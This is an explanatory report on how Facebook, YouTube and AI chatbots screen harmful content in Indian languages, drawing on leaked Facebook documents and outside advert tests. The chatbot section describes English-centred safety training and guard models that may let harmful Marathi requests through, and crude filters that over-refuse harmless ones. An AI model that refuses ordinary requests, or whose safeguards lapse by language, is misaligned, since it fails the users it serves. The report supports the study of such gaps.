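# What platform moderation failures in India predict for language models

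## How platforms and chatbots screen harmful content in Indian languages

Content moderation means finding posts or adverts that break a platform's rules and removing them or limiting their spread. In India, Meta's Facebook and WhatsApp and Google's YouTube gained hundreds of millions of users before either company could moderate well in most of the languages those users write. Journalists, researchers and former employees have documented the harms that followed, including hate speech and rumours that circulated before mob attacks. The same population is now adopting AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Chatbot developers also have to keep out harmful content, but they use different methods. Here, "coverage gap" means the difference in protection between English and another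 language, or between one country and another.

### Languages, scripts and users

The 2011 census's *Abstract of Speakers' Strength of Languages and Mother Tongues* lists 121 languages and 270 mother tongues with at least 10,000 speakers each in India. The constitution names 22 of the languages in a schedule, so they are called "scheduled languages". Hindi is by far the largest, with 528 million native speakers, or about 44% of the population. Bengali had 97 million, Marathi 83 million, Telugu 81 million and Tamil 69 million. Only about one Indian in ten spoke English at all, and almost nobody spoke it as a first language. The census defines Hindi broadly, including the 16 million speakers of Chhattisgarhi in its total.

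Hindi and Marathi share a script, Devanagari. Bengali and Assamese share another, Tamil and Telugu each have their own, and Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script. On phones, though, many people type these languages in Latin letters, producing what is called romanised text. The Hindi for "the weather is very nice today" becomes *aaj mausam bahut accha hai*. No authority fixes the spelling, so *bahut* may also be written *bohot* or *bahot*, and *accha* may be written *acha* or *achha*, giving at least nine ways to write this sentence. Some romanised words also have the same spelling as unrelated English words, such as Hindi *main*, which means "I".

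Code-mixed text combines two languages in one message, as in *kal meeting hai, please time par aana* ("there's a meeting tomorrow, please come on time"). Three of those seven words are English, so software that first sorts messages by language has no clearly correct category for the message. The other four are Hindi words written in the Latin alphabet, and a program trained only on Hindi in Devanagari may have no examples of them in that form.

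The number of people who write like this online has grown quickly. Munsif Vengattil reported for Reuters in January 2026 that India had nearly 1.02 billion internet users by September 2025, up from about 250 million in 2014. Figures for single platforms are less reliable, because neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, discloses them by country. The research firm DataReportal, which Vengattil cites, estimates that YouTube has 500 million users in India and Facebook has 403 million. NapoleonCat's *Social media users in India* (2026), which takes its data from the platforms' own marketing tools, lists 704 million Facebook users in August 2026. That is unlikely to be a count of individual people, since DataReportal finds only 500 million social media users in the whole country. Duplicate accounts may explain part of the difference.

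WhatsApp's user count in India, its largest market, is usually put at "over half a billion". That number comes from 2021 government figures, according to The Express Tribune's *Indian startup head appointed as new WhatsApp boss* (2026). People also use these services for news. In *India*, a chapter of the Reuters Institute's yearly survey of news audiences, about 58% of respondents relied on YouTube for news. But the respondents were mainly English speakers, so the survey is weakest on the people whom a gap in language coverage would affect.

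Chatbots have reached a comparable scale within a few years. OpenAI (2026) announced in February that ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India. By November the company's India head, Prabhjeet Singh, was ranking the country first in the world by weekly users and saying that its audience had doubled since January. Singh gave no new total, and as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) points out, nobody can work one out without the January baseline. (The tempting answer, 200 million, is a guess.)

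According to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), people aged 18 to 24 send just under half of all messages in the country, against about a third worldwide. Around 35% of messages concern work, and the rest are largely requests for practical guidance, information and help with writing. OpenAI breaks this use down by topic, age and likely gender but not by language, so the share of Indian conversations in Hindi or Tamil is unknown outside the company. That share will probably rise. *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026) reports that Singh said most of India does not use English as its main language, and that the company's real focus is therefore Hindi and the regional languages, along with voice features and cheaper phones.

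### One post on a platform

Suppose a man in Pune writes on Facebook, in Marathi, that shopkeepers of another religion are poisoning the food they sell and that the neighbourhood should drive them out. The post breaks Facebook's rules on hate speech. Facebook (2021) says it enforces its rules with a mixture of "reviewers and technology", and the technology usually checks a post before any reviewer does.

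A classifier is a program trained to flag one kind of content, such as hate speech, in particular languages. It learns from examples that people have labelled as hateful or harmless, then gives each new post a score, say between 0 and 1, which the platform compares with set cut-offs. For example, software might delete a post immediately if it scores above 0.9, show it to fewer people and queue it for human review if it scores between 0.6 and 0.9, and do nothing if it scores below 0.6. If the classifier was trained on Marathi examples, it may give the Pune post a score of 0.95. If it was trained only on Hindi, the shared script helps somewhat, but the score could be almost anything. If the platform runs no classifier on Marathi, the post goes out without a score.

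That leaves other users, who can report the post if they object to it, find the reporting menu and think it worth the trouble. If everyone in a group agrees with the author, perhaps nobody will report it. Reports go into a queue, which the platform has to rank because reports outnumber reviewers.

A human reviewer then compares the post with the rules. The reviewer needs to read Marathi and, ideally, know the local insults and recent events in Pune. Someone working from a machine translation may mistake the post for an odd complaint about food. The platform can delete the post, limit its spread or leave it alone. If the author appeals, the platform may restore the post.

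Mistakes at the last stage include both missing harmful content and acting against content that broke no rule. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year put "enforcement precision" on Facebook at around 91%, which would mean that roughly nine in every hundred actions were taken against content that had broken no rule. The figure is a worldwide average.

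A language can thus lose protection at several points, and each gap makes the others worse. Without a classifier, a platform depends entirely on reports, which need reviewers who can read them. In India, Facebook had gaps in both its classifiers and its review staff. Its spokesperson told Saaliq and Pathi (2021), for *Facebook has struggled to curb divisive content in India*, that its hate-speech classifiers had been extended to include four Indian languages, while leaked documents obtained by the two reporters described a shortage of moderators for local languages.

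YouTube's process is broadly similar, except that software must also handle speech and pictures. WhatsApp, by contrast, encrypts private messages end to end, meaning that only the sender and the recipients can read them, so the company cannot run a classifier over the text on its servers. A rumour in a family group therefore skips this first step of the process. WhatsApp sees the content of a message when a recipient reports it.

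### How to measure the screening

Prevalence is the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) explained that it counts views rather than posts because content does harm when people see it, and a few posts reach huge audiences while others go unread. Meta reported that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, or about 20 views in every 10,000.

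Prevalence is a sensible measure of harm, but a worldwide average can hide a high rate of hate speech in a language with few users. Suppose a platform has 1 billion views, of which 10 million are of posts in one Indian language. If hate speech accounts for 0.5% of views in that language and 0.05% of views everywhere else, users of that language see it at ten times the rate of everyone else, but this raises the worldwide prevalence only from 0.05% to 0.0545%.

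Measuring prevalence also requires judging which of the sampled views were of hateful posts. Meta says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it now uses AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same hateful posts as the classifier, a hateful post in a poorly covered language could stay up and also go uncounted.

The action rate is the share of user reports that the platform acts on. If people report 300 posts and the platform acts on 90 of them, the action rate is 30%.

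The proactive rate is the share of removed content that software found before any user reported it. It doesn't measure how much of the hate on a platform the software catches, because it excludes hate that stays up. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives this rate for hateful conduct, along with the amount of content acted on, prevalence, appeals and restored posts. It doesn't give an action rate or break the figures down by language.

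A platform can have a high proactive rate, the share of removed posts that its software found before users reported them, while leaving most hate speech up. In a hypothetical case, users of one language publish 1,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 10, all found by software. Its proactive rate is 100%, though 99% of the hateful posts stay up. If users report 300 of the remaining posts and the platform ignores every report, its action rate is zero but its proactive rate is still 100%. If the platform then hires reviewers who read the language, and they remove 90 of the reported posts, total removals rise from 10 to 100. The proactive rate, which is the headline measure, falls to 10%, so the platform appears to be doing much worse even though it removed ten times as many posts.

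An audit does not solve this problem. Facebook engaged the accounting firm EY in 2021 to validate that it measured and reported its metrics correctly, but a correctly calculated 100% would have passed even if Facebook had missed many hateful posts. Readers need to know how many hateful posts existed in each language, and finding that out requires people who can read the posts.

### One request to a chatbot

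Suppose the man in Pune instead asks a chatbot, in Marathi, to write a convincing message for his neighbours about the poisoned food. No post exists yet, and the developer aims to prevent one from ever being made.

Most of the protection comes from training, long before the request. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and it picks up whatever Marathi the collection contains. Later, in safety training, it learns to decline harmful requests or handle them safely. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) lists the main techniques: reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings of answers steer the model; Constitutional AI, where a written set of principles partly replaces those ratings; and instruction tuning, where the model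 trains on example requests with suitable answers. Developers use mostly English data for all three. A model may therefore know enough Marathi to write the message but have learned to refuse it almost entirely from English examples. Whether the refusal carries over depends on how similarly the model processes the Marathi and English requests internally, and nobody can tell that from its fluency.

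Many developers add a guard model, a separate model that checks requests to a language model, or its answers, for harm. If it flags the Pune request, the user gets a refusal before the main model responds. Otherwise, the main model refuses or answers, and a second check may block the answer before the user sees it. A guard model does much the same job as a platform's classifier and has a similar weakness. Mustafa and Wu observe that multilingual safety tools often inherit the balance of languages in the datasets used to build them.

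The chatbot can also be too strict. A student who asks in Marathi how rumours led to a riot in the 1940s, for a history essay, has made a harmless request, but a crude filter that reacts to the Marathi words for "riot" and "rumour" would block the student along with the man in Pune. A low rate of harmful answers in a language is therefore not enough to show good protection, because the system might be over-refusing harmless requests.

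Platforms rely partly on other users to report harmful posts, but chatbots have no counterpart to this. At first, only the person who requested a chatbot's answer sees it, and they are unlikely to report it for giving them what they wanted. Other people see the text only after that person shares it, for example on WhatsApp.

### Why a language with millions of speakers can be low-resource

Platform classifiers, safety training and guard models all need text, usually labelled. A low-resource language is one with little good digital text or labelled data for training software, however many people speak it. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, counting both India and Bangladesh, according to Mustafa and Wu, yet researchers still commonly class it as low-resource. Everyday speech adds nothing to the public web, and Bengali speakers may study and do office work in English, keep their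 Bengali for private chats, or type it in Latin letters that a program collecting Bengali text does not recognise.

Mustafa and Wu distinguish several shortages that the term "low-resource" covers. *Data scarcity* is a lack of training text. Researchers gauge it by, for instance, a language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public copy of web pages, or its number of Wikipedia articles. *Evaluation scarcity* is a lack of benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that would show whether a system is safe in the language. *Institutional scarcity* is a lack of the research groups, trained annotators and community involvement needed to produce training text or benchmarks.

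The distinction between a shortage of data and a shortage of safety tests matters because a language can have one without the other. Bengali is short of data but has at least two purpose-built benchmarks, BanglaGuard and BengaliMoralBench. Another language might have a fair amount of text on the web but no safety test, so nobody would know how well its speakers were protected.

Of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 9 of the 10 that test capability focus on low-resource languages, compared with 7 of the 27 that test safety. They chose the 37 for relevance to multilingual testing, so these proportions don't describe the whole field. Linguists worked on one capability benchmark, BharatBench, across 22 Indian languages, and no safety benchmark for Indian languages has involved linguists on that scale. A developer can therefore find out that a model is good at Odia or Assamese before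 it can find out whether the model is safe in them. Of the 37 benchmarks, 34 cover only written text, while OpenAI is counting on voice to bring in its next Indian users.

More funding can fix some of these shortages faster than others. A company that makes Marathi a priority can commission labelled Marathi posts within months. Creating a large body of Marathi web text, or training a generation of researchers who know which local phrases are threats, would be harder. Pretraining on many languages at once may also let a model apply what it learned in English to languages with few examples, which a classifier trained separately for each language cannot do. Platforms and chatbots face the same shortages of text and expertise but use what is available differently, so it is unclear whether the platforms' record in India predicts where language models will protect people less.

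## What leaked Facebook documents show about India

The most detailed account of how Facebook screened Indian languages comes from its own employees. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the company's civic integrity team, secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents before leaving in May 2021. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, her lawyers used them to file at least eight complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that Facebook had misled investors. The lawyers also gave redacted copies to Congress, and a consortium of news organisations read the redacted versions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) describes the collection, usually called the Facebook Papers, as a mix of presentations, research studies, staff discussions and strategy memos. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, while news stories about the documents were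 still coming out, so its replies appear under both names.

### The test account of February 2019

On 4 February 2019 a Facebook researcher opened an account to find out what a new user in India would see. For three weeks, the researcher followed a rule to join the groups, watch the videos and explore the pages that Facebook's software recommended (Frenkel and Alba, 2021, *Facebook grapples with Indian hate army*).

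The account had no friends, so its feed was almost empty at first. What did appear came mostly from Facebook's video tabs, and the software often suggested soft-core pornography, according to an Indian Express report that Hindutva Watch reprints. On 14 February, a suicide bomber in Kashmir killed more than 40 Indian soldiers, and India responded with air strikes on Pakistan. The recommended groups, many with tens of thousands of members, filled with anti-Pakistan and anti-Muslim posts and photographs of corpses. Saaliq and Pathi report that a feature called "Popular Across Facebook" promoted unverified posts about the air strikes, including a picture of a napalm bomb from a video game. The researcher wrote that they had seen more images of dead people in three weeks than in their entire life.

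One test account can't show how common such content was. Most users have friends, whose posts would have diluted the recommendations, and the researcher conceded that these were not average weeks. The test is better evidence that Facebook's own software supplied the content without anyone looking for it, which gave the company's screening more to catch. The researcher also noted "blind spots" in "local language content", but it is hard to tell which language, because reports differ on where the imaginary user lived. Frenkel and Alba place the user in Kerala, where most people speak Malayalam, while the Washington Post reporting in News India Times' *How Facebook neglected the rest of the world* describes a woman in North India.

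A company spokesperson replied without disputing what the researcher saw, saying that the test had "inspired deeper, more rigorous analysis" of the recommendation systems and that Facebook had since stopped recommending borderline content and political groups.

In early 2019, senior managers heard a more reassuring assessment. Notes from a review with Chris Cox, then one of the company's top executives, record a "comparatively low prevalence of problem content" in India, according to The Wire. The note-taker added that country-level figures might mask regional problems, much as a worldwide average can hide what happens in one language. By 2021 the company's view had changed, and its ranking of at-risk countries put India among five at "severe risk" or worse of societal violence, alongside Ethiopia, Myanmar, Syria and Yemen, according to *Integrity or Influence?*, a working paper from Harvard's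 Shorenstein Center.

### "Communal Conflict in India", July 2020

Facebook's researchers studied India's religious tensions at more length in a two-part presentation dated 14 July 2020, "Communal Conflict in India". In Indian usage, "communal" conflict is conflict between religious communities. The researchers looked at posts and visited key cities, according to Madhyamam. The presentation covers three crises: the protests that began in December 2019 against the Citizenship (Amendment) Act, which eases citizenship for migrants of several religions but not for Muslims; the Delhi riots of February 2020; and rumours in the first weeks of the pandemic blaming Muslims for spreading the virus.

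The best-known finding is that the prevalence of inflammatory content, its share of all content views, rose by more than 300%. The Caravan's *Internal Facebook document highlights spike in anti-Muslim content during CAA protests* (2022) notes that the baseline is unclear and that Meta did not answer questions about it. The absolute figure is more informative. The Wire quotes the researchers as writing that prevalence in Hindi and Urdu had spiked to "as high as 1% in India", comparable to Pakistan and higher than in most other countries that Facebook considered at risk. User reports of hate speech also rose by more than 80% during these crises, so the spike was probably not just a result of how Facebook measured prevalence.

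In interviews, a Hindu man in Delhi described frequent messages warning that Muslims were about to kill Hindus, and a Muslim man in Mumbai said the hatred on Facebook made him fear for his life. Newslaundry (2021) reports that both Hindus and Muslims told the researchers they felt more comfortable sharing harmful content when they thought only people of their own religion would see it, and that they most often named WhatsApp groups as the place for this. This is a problem for any system that relies on user reports, because members of like-minded groups have little reason to file them.

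Facebook's staff internally called the Delhi riots, which killed 53 people, most of them Muslims, "a hate event". The Wire, citing the Wall Street Journal's reading of the presentation, reports that the researchers found rumours and calls to violence had circulated in late February, particularly on WhatsApp. Because WhatsApp encrypts private messages, the researchers presumably learned this from users and could not count the messages.

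Facebook's public posts are easier to trace. MPR News' *Facebook dithered in curbing divisive user content in India* (2021), a longer version of Saaliq and Pathi's story, describes a video in which a politician from Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) told supporters to clear mostly Muslim protesters from a Delhi road if the police didn't. Riots broke out within hours, and Facebook removed the video only after it had thousands of views and shares. Members of a civil society collective told the Washington Post that calls for violence against Muslims stayed up after users had flagged them. Facebook said it had removed content that praised or supported the violence.

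The July 2020 presentation also shows how Facebook's handling of user reports differed by language. In English, Facebook was acting on reported hate content at four times the rate of 1 June 2019. According to The Caravan, this was because Facebook acted on a larger share of reports, not because users filed more. In Bengali, that share fell, though news accounts differ on how far. The Wire reported that it "slowly reduced" after March 2020, but The Federal's *Unmasking of Facebook; letting problematic content slip past its radar* quotes the document's own wording: action on Bengali content had "fallen off almost completely since March". The researchers attributed this to Facebook acting on a smaller share of reports while users were reporting more.

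The measure that had "fallen off" was probably the amount of Bengali hate content Facebook acted on per daily user, which the presentation also tracked, because a falling action rate can't cause itself. If so, the action rate must have dropped even more steeply. For example, suppose users at first filed 1,000 Bengali reports a week and Facebook acted on 300, and later they filed 2,000 a week and it acted on only 30. Actions would have fallen 90%, but the action rate would have fallen 95%, from 30% to 1.5%.

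Meta's spokesperson said action rates on reports are generally low because much reported content breaks no rule, some reports lack the details needed to find the post, and others concern private disputes. People may well report more harmless posts during a panic, but that should have lowered the rate in English too, and the English rate rose. Inflammatory content in Bengali was also rising in late March, according to The Caravan, so there was more to act on. A shortage of people or software able to judge Bengali posts fits these facts better than a rise in harmless reports, although this is an inference. The first lockdown began the same month and may have made an existing shortage worse.

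### Missing classifiers for Hindi and Bengali

In a study titled "Adversarial Harmful Networks: India Case Study", Facebook researchers examined groups, pages and accounts that promoted the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist organisation with close ties to the BJP. They found posts comparing Muslims to pigs and dogs, false claims about the Quran, and calls to drive Muslims out of India. One campaign, similar to the invented post about poisoned food in Pune, accused Muslim clerics of spitting on food and spreading Covid-19. The researchers wrote that much of this content was "never flagged or actioned" because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers.

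The study's date matters for judging Meta's reply, and the sources disagree about it. The Indian Express dates it to early 2019, Frenkel and Alba date it to March 2021, and the SEC complaint gives no date. The Harvard working paper supports the later date, since one of the posts it reproduces from the study is dated 7 March 2021.

In reply, Meta told the Indian Express that it had run hate-speech classifiers in Hindi and Bengali "from 2018" and had added classifiers for violence and incitement in both languages in early 2021. It told the Associated Press and the Washington Post that the Hindi hate-speech classifier started in 2018 and the Bengali one in 2020. The Quint's *Facebook Was Aware of Anti-Muslim Content During Assam Polls, Took Little Action* dates the Hindi classifier to early 2020 and the Bengali one to later that year. Most of these accounts would be consistent if "Hindi and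 Bengali starting in 2018", as the company also phrased it, meant that Hindi came first and Bengali two years later. But in all of them, both hate-speech classifiers existed by March 2021, when the researchers were complaining that they lacked them.

The two sides may have meant different classifiers. A classifier trained to recognise insults against a religious group won't necessarily flag a call to gather at a mosque with sticks, which may contain no insult. The study described the posts as having violent and inciting intent, and Facebook had only just introduced its incitement classifiers in Hindi and Bengali, or was about to. But this can't be the whole explanation, because comparing Muslims to pigs is hate speech by any ordinary definition, and a working hate-speech classifier should have caught it.

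Even where a classifier exists, it can miss most of what it is meant to find. Frenkel and Alba report that Facebook did not have enough data in Hindi and Bengali to police the content adequately. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 Bengali posts are hateful. A classifier trained on few examples might have to flag 3% of the harmless posts to catch 800 of the hateful ones. That is 2,970 false alarms, so almost four in five of its flags would be wrong. With a much stricter cut-off, it might flag 50 hateful posts and 10 harmless ones. The company could then delete what it flags with few mistakes, but the classifier would miss 950 hateful posts, which an employee could fairly describe as never flagged. Training on more labelled Bengali posts would let the classifier catch more hateful posts with fewer false alarms.

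The form of a post also affects whether software can catch it. The study's examples included videos and an edited photograph, and a program that reads only text can do little with either. It would also miss posts in Romanised Hindi. The documents also show a shortage of people to review the posts that the software did flag.

Other employees made the same complaint more bluntly. In August 2020 one wrote after an internal call that the company's AI seemed unable to identify "vernacular languages", and another could not believe that India lacked even basic keyword detection. Meta called the claim about its AI incorrect and listed hate-speech classifiers for Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. That list omits Marathi and Telugu, which each have more native speakers than Tamil according to the census. Frenkel and Alba report that Facebook had trained its AI on five of the 22 languages that India's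 constitution recognises. An internal audit from June 2020 also found that Facebook's systems in India could not identify links to misinformation.

### Assamese before the 2021 state election

Facebook had no hate-speech classifier for Assamese. Assam, in the north-east, elected its state assembly between 27 March and 6 April 2021. The Signal's *What Meta (formerly Facebook) Knew About India* reports that a planning document from that period called the state "of particular concern" because the classifier was missing.

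Facebook had known about this for at least a year. Outside researchers gave the company a presentation on Assam on 8 February 2020, according to The Wire's reconstruction from the leaked files. The researchers had interviewed people and held two workshops in the state. They said the conflict there was more about language than religion, with Assamese speakers set against Bengali speakers, and that Bengali-speaking Muslims faced the worst abuse. In an earlier report on Assamese hate speech, which TIME covered, the campaign group Avaaz had found posts that called Bengali Muslims "parasites" and "rats".

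The researchers offered Facebook a starting list of two Assamese words used to insult Bengali speakers and two Facebook groups or pages, to help it find such content. One was a page the Assam police had already asked Facebook to take down for hate-mongering. When The Wire checked in 2021, the page was still up, with 97,000 followers.

Two words are too few to train a classifier, but they can be used in a keyword filter. In 2020, Facebook began work on showing posts with key Assamese hate words to fewer people. The internal documents also warn about the limits of this method. The word *Miya*, for instance, is an insult for Bengali-speaking Muslims in Assam, but some of them have reclaimed it in their own poetry. A filter that limits every post containing the word would also reduce the reach of those poems.

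The Bengali classifier may not have helped much either. Bengali and Assamese share a script, but the Bengali hate speech used to train a classifier would have included few of the insults that Assamese speakers use against Bengalis. Until Facebook built something better, it relied on human reviewers and outside fact-checkers for Assamese. Meta told The Wire that it had tracked the risks around the election closely and used emergency measures to slow the spread of inflammatory content, especially videos. This doesn't contradict the claim that Facebook lacked an Assamese classifier, because the measures Meta described were a substitute for one.

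### The 97% claim

Facebook's main public evidence that its software worked was its proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that automated systems found before any human flagged it. In a statement that The Wire quotes, the company put this rate at 97%, up from 80.5% in late 2019. The rate leaves out any hate speech that Facebook didn't remove.

In one internal study, Facebook's researchers estimated that the company took action on about 2% of hate speech. In another document, staff wrote that it deleted less than 5%, and called even this optimistic. These estimates are compatible with the 97% figure, which would hold if software had found nearly all of the few posts that Facebook removed.

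Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, responded to the whistleblower's allegations with a different measure. He said hate speech made up only 0.05% of content views, and that this figure had roughly halved in three quarters. This could also be true, because posts that stay up may get few views, especially if software limits their spread. But as NDTV points out, the 0.05% covers all countries. A low worldwide figure doesn't rule out a much higher one in Hindi. The 1% peak that Facebook's researchers found in Hindi and Urdu is twenty times as high, though the comparison is rough because the 0.05% is an average from a different year, and "inflammatory content" appears to include rumours as well as hate speech.

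The estimates of 2% and 5% aren't specific to India either. Just Security cautions that executives and internal researchers framed their numbers so differently that outsiders can hardly compare them. The rate in a single country can be far below the average. According to International Crisis Group, Facebook's researchers estimated that the platform acted on 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan because of gaps in its language capabilities.

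### The misinformation budget

One document on Facebook's resources showed that the company allocated 87% of its global budget for time spent classifying misinformation to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world. The Washington Post, citing a 2020 summary, gives the split as 84% to 16%. The United States and Canada together had about 10% of Facebook's daily users, so Facebook spent roughly 60 times as much per user on the United States as on the rest of the world by the first split, and about 47 times as much by the second. Yet Digital Planet notes that 52.5% of the company's revenue came from outside the United States and Canada in the first quarter of 2021.

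Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesperson, replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out the company's fact-checking partners, most of whom are outside the United States. The objection is reasonable, and including these partners would narrow the gap by an unknown amount. The budget was also for misinformation, so its split shouldn't be applied to all moderation, and some of the work on English would also protect English-speaking users in India. Even so, the split is hard to reconcile with the importance Facebook gave India elsewhere. The Wire reports that the complaints list India, Brazil and the United States as the only "Tier-0" countries, which got the most attention during elections. The misinformation budget instead grouped India with France and Italy in the "rest of the world".

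### Content that Facebook had already found

More classifiers and reviewers help only if the company acts on what they find. In several Indian cases, Facebook had found the content, or the accounts behind it, but refrained from acting.

In Facebook posts, the BJP politician T. Raja Singh called for the shooting of Rohingya Muslims, described Muslims as traitors and threatened to demolish mosques. By March 2020, Facebook's moderation staff had concluded that Singh had broken the hate-speech rules and qualified as a "dangerous individual", and they recommended a permanent ban. Ankhi Das, who ran public policy for Facebook in India, opposed the ban. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2020 that Das had told staff that acting against a colleague of Modi could hurt the company's business prospects (Fortune, 2020). Facebook banned Singh on 3 September, about three weeks after that report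 and some six months after the recommendation, and Das resigned in October.

Facebook's leaders told employees that politics had not influenced the decision. They said a specialist team made such designations and the India policy team supplied only one input, which could include the "regulatory risks" of enforcement. They also said Facebook had removed the hateful posts as soon as it learned of them. Employees were not convinced. One asked whether nobody had flagged a prominent politician calling for violence against Muslims. Another pointed out that the review had taken more than six months, while Indian regulators had approved Facebook's investment in the telecoms company Jio in two months.

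In an internal note of December 2020, "Political Influences on Content Policy", Facebook employees wrote that the Indian policy team had exempted a politician who regularly posted hate speech from normal punishment "for explicitly political considerations". Meta answered that the people who write its content rules work independently of those who deal with governments, and that no single team's opinion outweighs the others. In May 2020, however, Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, had said that a single policy organisation was responsible both for the rules and for keeping governments happy. Some exemptions were routine, such as the "white list" Facebook kept during the 2019 election of politicians whose posts its fact-checkers would not check.

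Facebook had several reasons for holding back. According to an internal document from 2021, its staff also considered banning the Bajrang Dal, a Hindu nationalist group that had used WhatsApp to organise and incite violence. The security team had warned earlier that a crackdown might endanger the company's employees and business in India. In October 2021 Facebook had still not banned the group. *Integrity or Influence?* adds that the Indian government can block services, as it did with TikTok in June 2020, so a platform may have to weigh enforcing its rules against being able to operate at all. A threat to staff or to the whole service is a more serious reason to hold back than lost advertising, though the difference matters little to people threatened by the posts left up.

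Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, released a separate set of records about fake accounts. The Caravan's *How Facebook delayed action on inauthentic accounts benefitting BJP MP Vinod Sonkar* (2022) follows these records almost day by day. In December 2019, Zhang reported four networks of fake or compromised accounts inflating the likes, comments and shares on politicians' posts. Two networks promoted politicians from Congress, the main opposition party, and one promoted BJP politicians. The fourth and smallest, with about fifty accounts, promoted Vinod Sonkar, a BJP member of parliament. Colleagues confirmed Zhang's findings and agreed to lock the accounts until their owners proved their identity.

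Facebook did this to the other three networks. Before it reached the Sonkar network, a manager noticed that one of the accounts, Sonkar's own, carried the internal labels "Government partner" and "High Priority Indian". Zhang suggested locking every account except that one, and made five requests for action in all. Facebook never acted on the network, Zhang told The Caravan in *India’s importance for Facebook is a double-edged sword*.

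Colleagues gave other reasons for the delay. The specialist team was busy with the citizenship protests, and one investigator saw no politically motivated coordination. Party bias alone doesn't explain the outcome, because Facebook had locked the other BJP network. Facebook seems to have treated this network differently because of its direct link to a sitting member of parliament. Better language technology would not have helped here, since staff had already identified the accounts and agreed on the penalty.

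In the RSS study, however, the two problems occur together. The researchers attributed the unflagged posts to missing classifiers, but also noted that "political sensitivities" had kept Facebook from nominating the group for designation as dangerous. The study doesn't show how many of the posts Facebook would have removed if it had fixed only one of these problems.

### Selected documents from one company

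Facebook objected in October 2021 that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions about the company. The objection has some merit, because Haugen worked on a team whose job was to find harms, and she copied files to show that the company had misled people. A memo about a Tamil classifier that worked well would have been less likely to end up in the collection. Selection can make failures look more common than they were, but it doesn't account for individual findings such as the collapse in action on Bengali content. Meta's spokespeople mostly responded with context and dates, and did not deny that employees had written the documents.

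Stone also told the Wall Street Journal that some of the reports were "working documents" containing leads for discussion, not complete investigations. That caution applies most to the RSS study, which used selected examples and did not measure how common such posts were, and less to the action rates, which came from Facebook's own records.

Journalists mostly worked from redacted copies and introduced some errors of their own. Frenkel and Alba, for instance, report that over 40% of top *views* in West Bengal were fake or inauthentic. In the complaint, the figure is 40% of the sampled top *posters* on civic topics, which describes accounts rather than what people saw.

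The leaked documents cover only one company. YouTube has had no comparable leak, so we can't tell from them whether Google moderated Hindi or Assamese any better. They also end in the spring of 2021, when Haugen left Facebook. Meta says it switched on its Hindi and Bengali incitement classifiers early that year, too late for the documents to show how well the classifiers worked.

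## What outside tests, surveys and interviews found

Outsiders can test a platform's screening without leaked documents or the company's help. For example, they can write adverts that clearly break the platform's rules, submit them for approval and withdraw them before anyone sees them. Because they know how many they submitted, they can calculate the share that the platform missed, which its proactive rate does not measure.

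### Election adverts on YouTube

In *Votes will not be counted* (2024), the campaign groups Access Now and Global Witness report that YouTube approved all 48 election disinformation adverts they submitted shortly before India's 2024 general election. The groups wrote 16 short texts in English, translated each into Hindi and Telugu, and turned all 48 into plain videos with black words on a coloured background. They uploaded the videos from three accounts, scheduled them for a distant date and allowed up to a day for review, since YouTube states that it reviews most adverts within one business day.

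The adverts clearly broke YouTube's rules. One told people that they could vote by texting a number, which YouTube's policy on election misinformation gave as an example of forbidden content.

YouTube approved the English adverts as well as the Telugu ones, so weak Telugu classifiers alone can't explain the approvals. Before the 2022 midterms in the United States, YouTube rejected every election disinformation advert that Global Witness submitted in English and Spanish, and banned the group's channel. Around the same time, it approved all the similar adverts that Global Witness submitted in Portuguese before Brazil's election.

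Language alone therefore can't explain why YouTube missed the Indian adverts. Google may apply stricter checks to adverts about American elections, or may have trained its classifiers mostly on American examples. The company had also laid off thousands of workers in the year before the Indian test, including some who enforced content rules, though that wouldn't explain the Brazilian result of 2022. YouTube's software may also have lacked local knowledge. One advert gave a false minimum voting age, which a program can catch only if it has the correct age. But some of the 16 texts, such as the claim that people could vote by text message, would have been just as false in an American election.

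To separate these explanations, someone would have to submit the same English adverts in both countries in the same week. The results also do not show that language made no difference within India. YouTube approved every advert, so its review of Telugu adverts could not have been worse than its review of English ones. A gap could appear only if YouTube rejected at least some of the English adverts.

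The 48 adverts also provide less evidence than 48 unrelated ones would, because they repeat 16 texts in the same format. If each text counts once, a system that rejects 17% of such adverts would approve all 16 about one time in twenty. YouTube's true rejection rate was probably low, but not necessarily zero.

Google replied that none of the adverts ever ran, that it enforces its election policy in several Indian languages, and that an advert which passes "an initial technical check" may still fail a later one. It said the testers had deleted these adverts before the remaining reviews could take place. Access Now and Global Witness answered that they had waited long enough for YouTube to review and approve the adverts. They added that an advertiser can publish within hours, so people may see an advert before a later check. Google is right that the test covers only the part of its process before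 publication. But Google didn't say when the later reviews would have happened or explain why the American adverts had failed.

### Hateful adverts on Facebook

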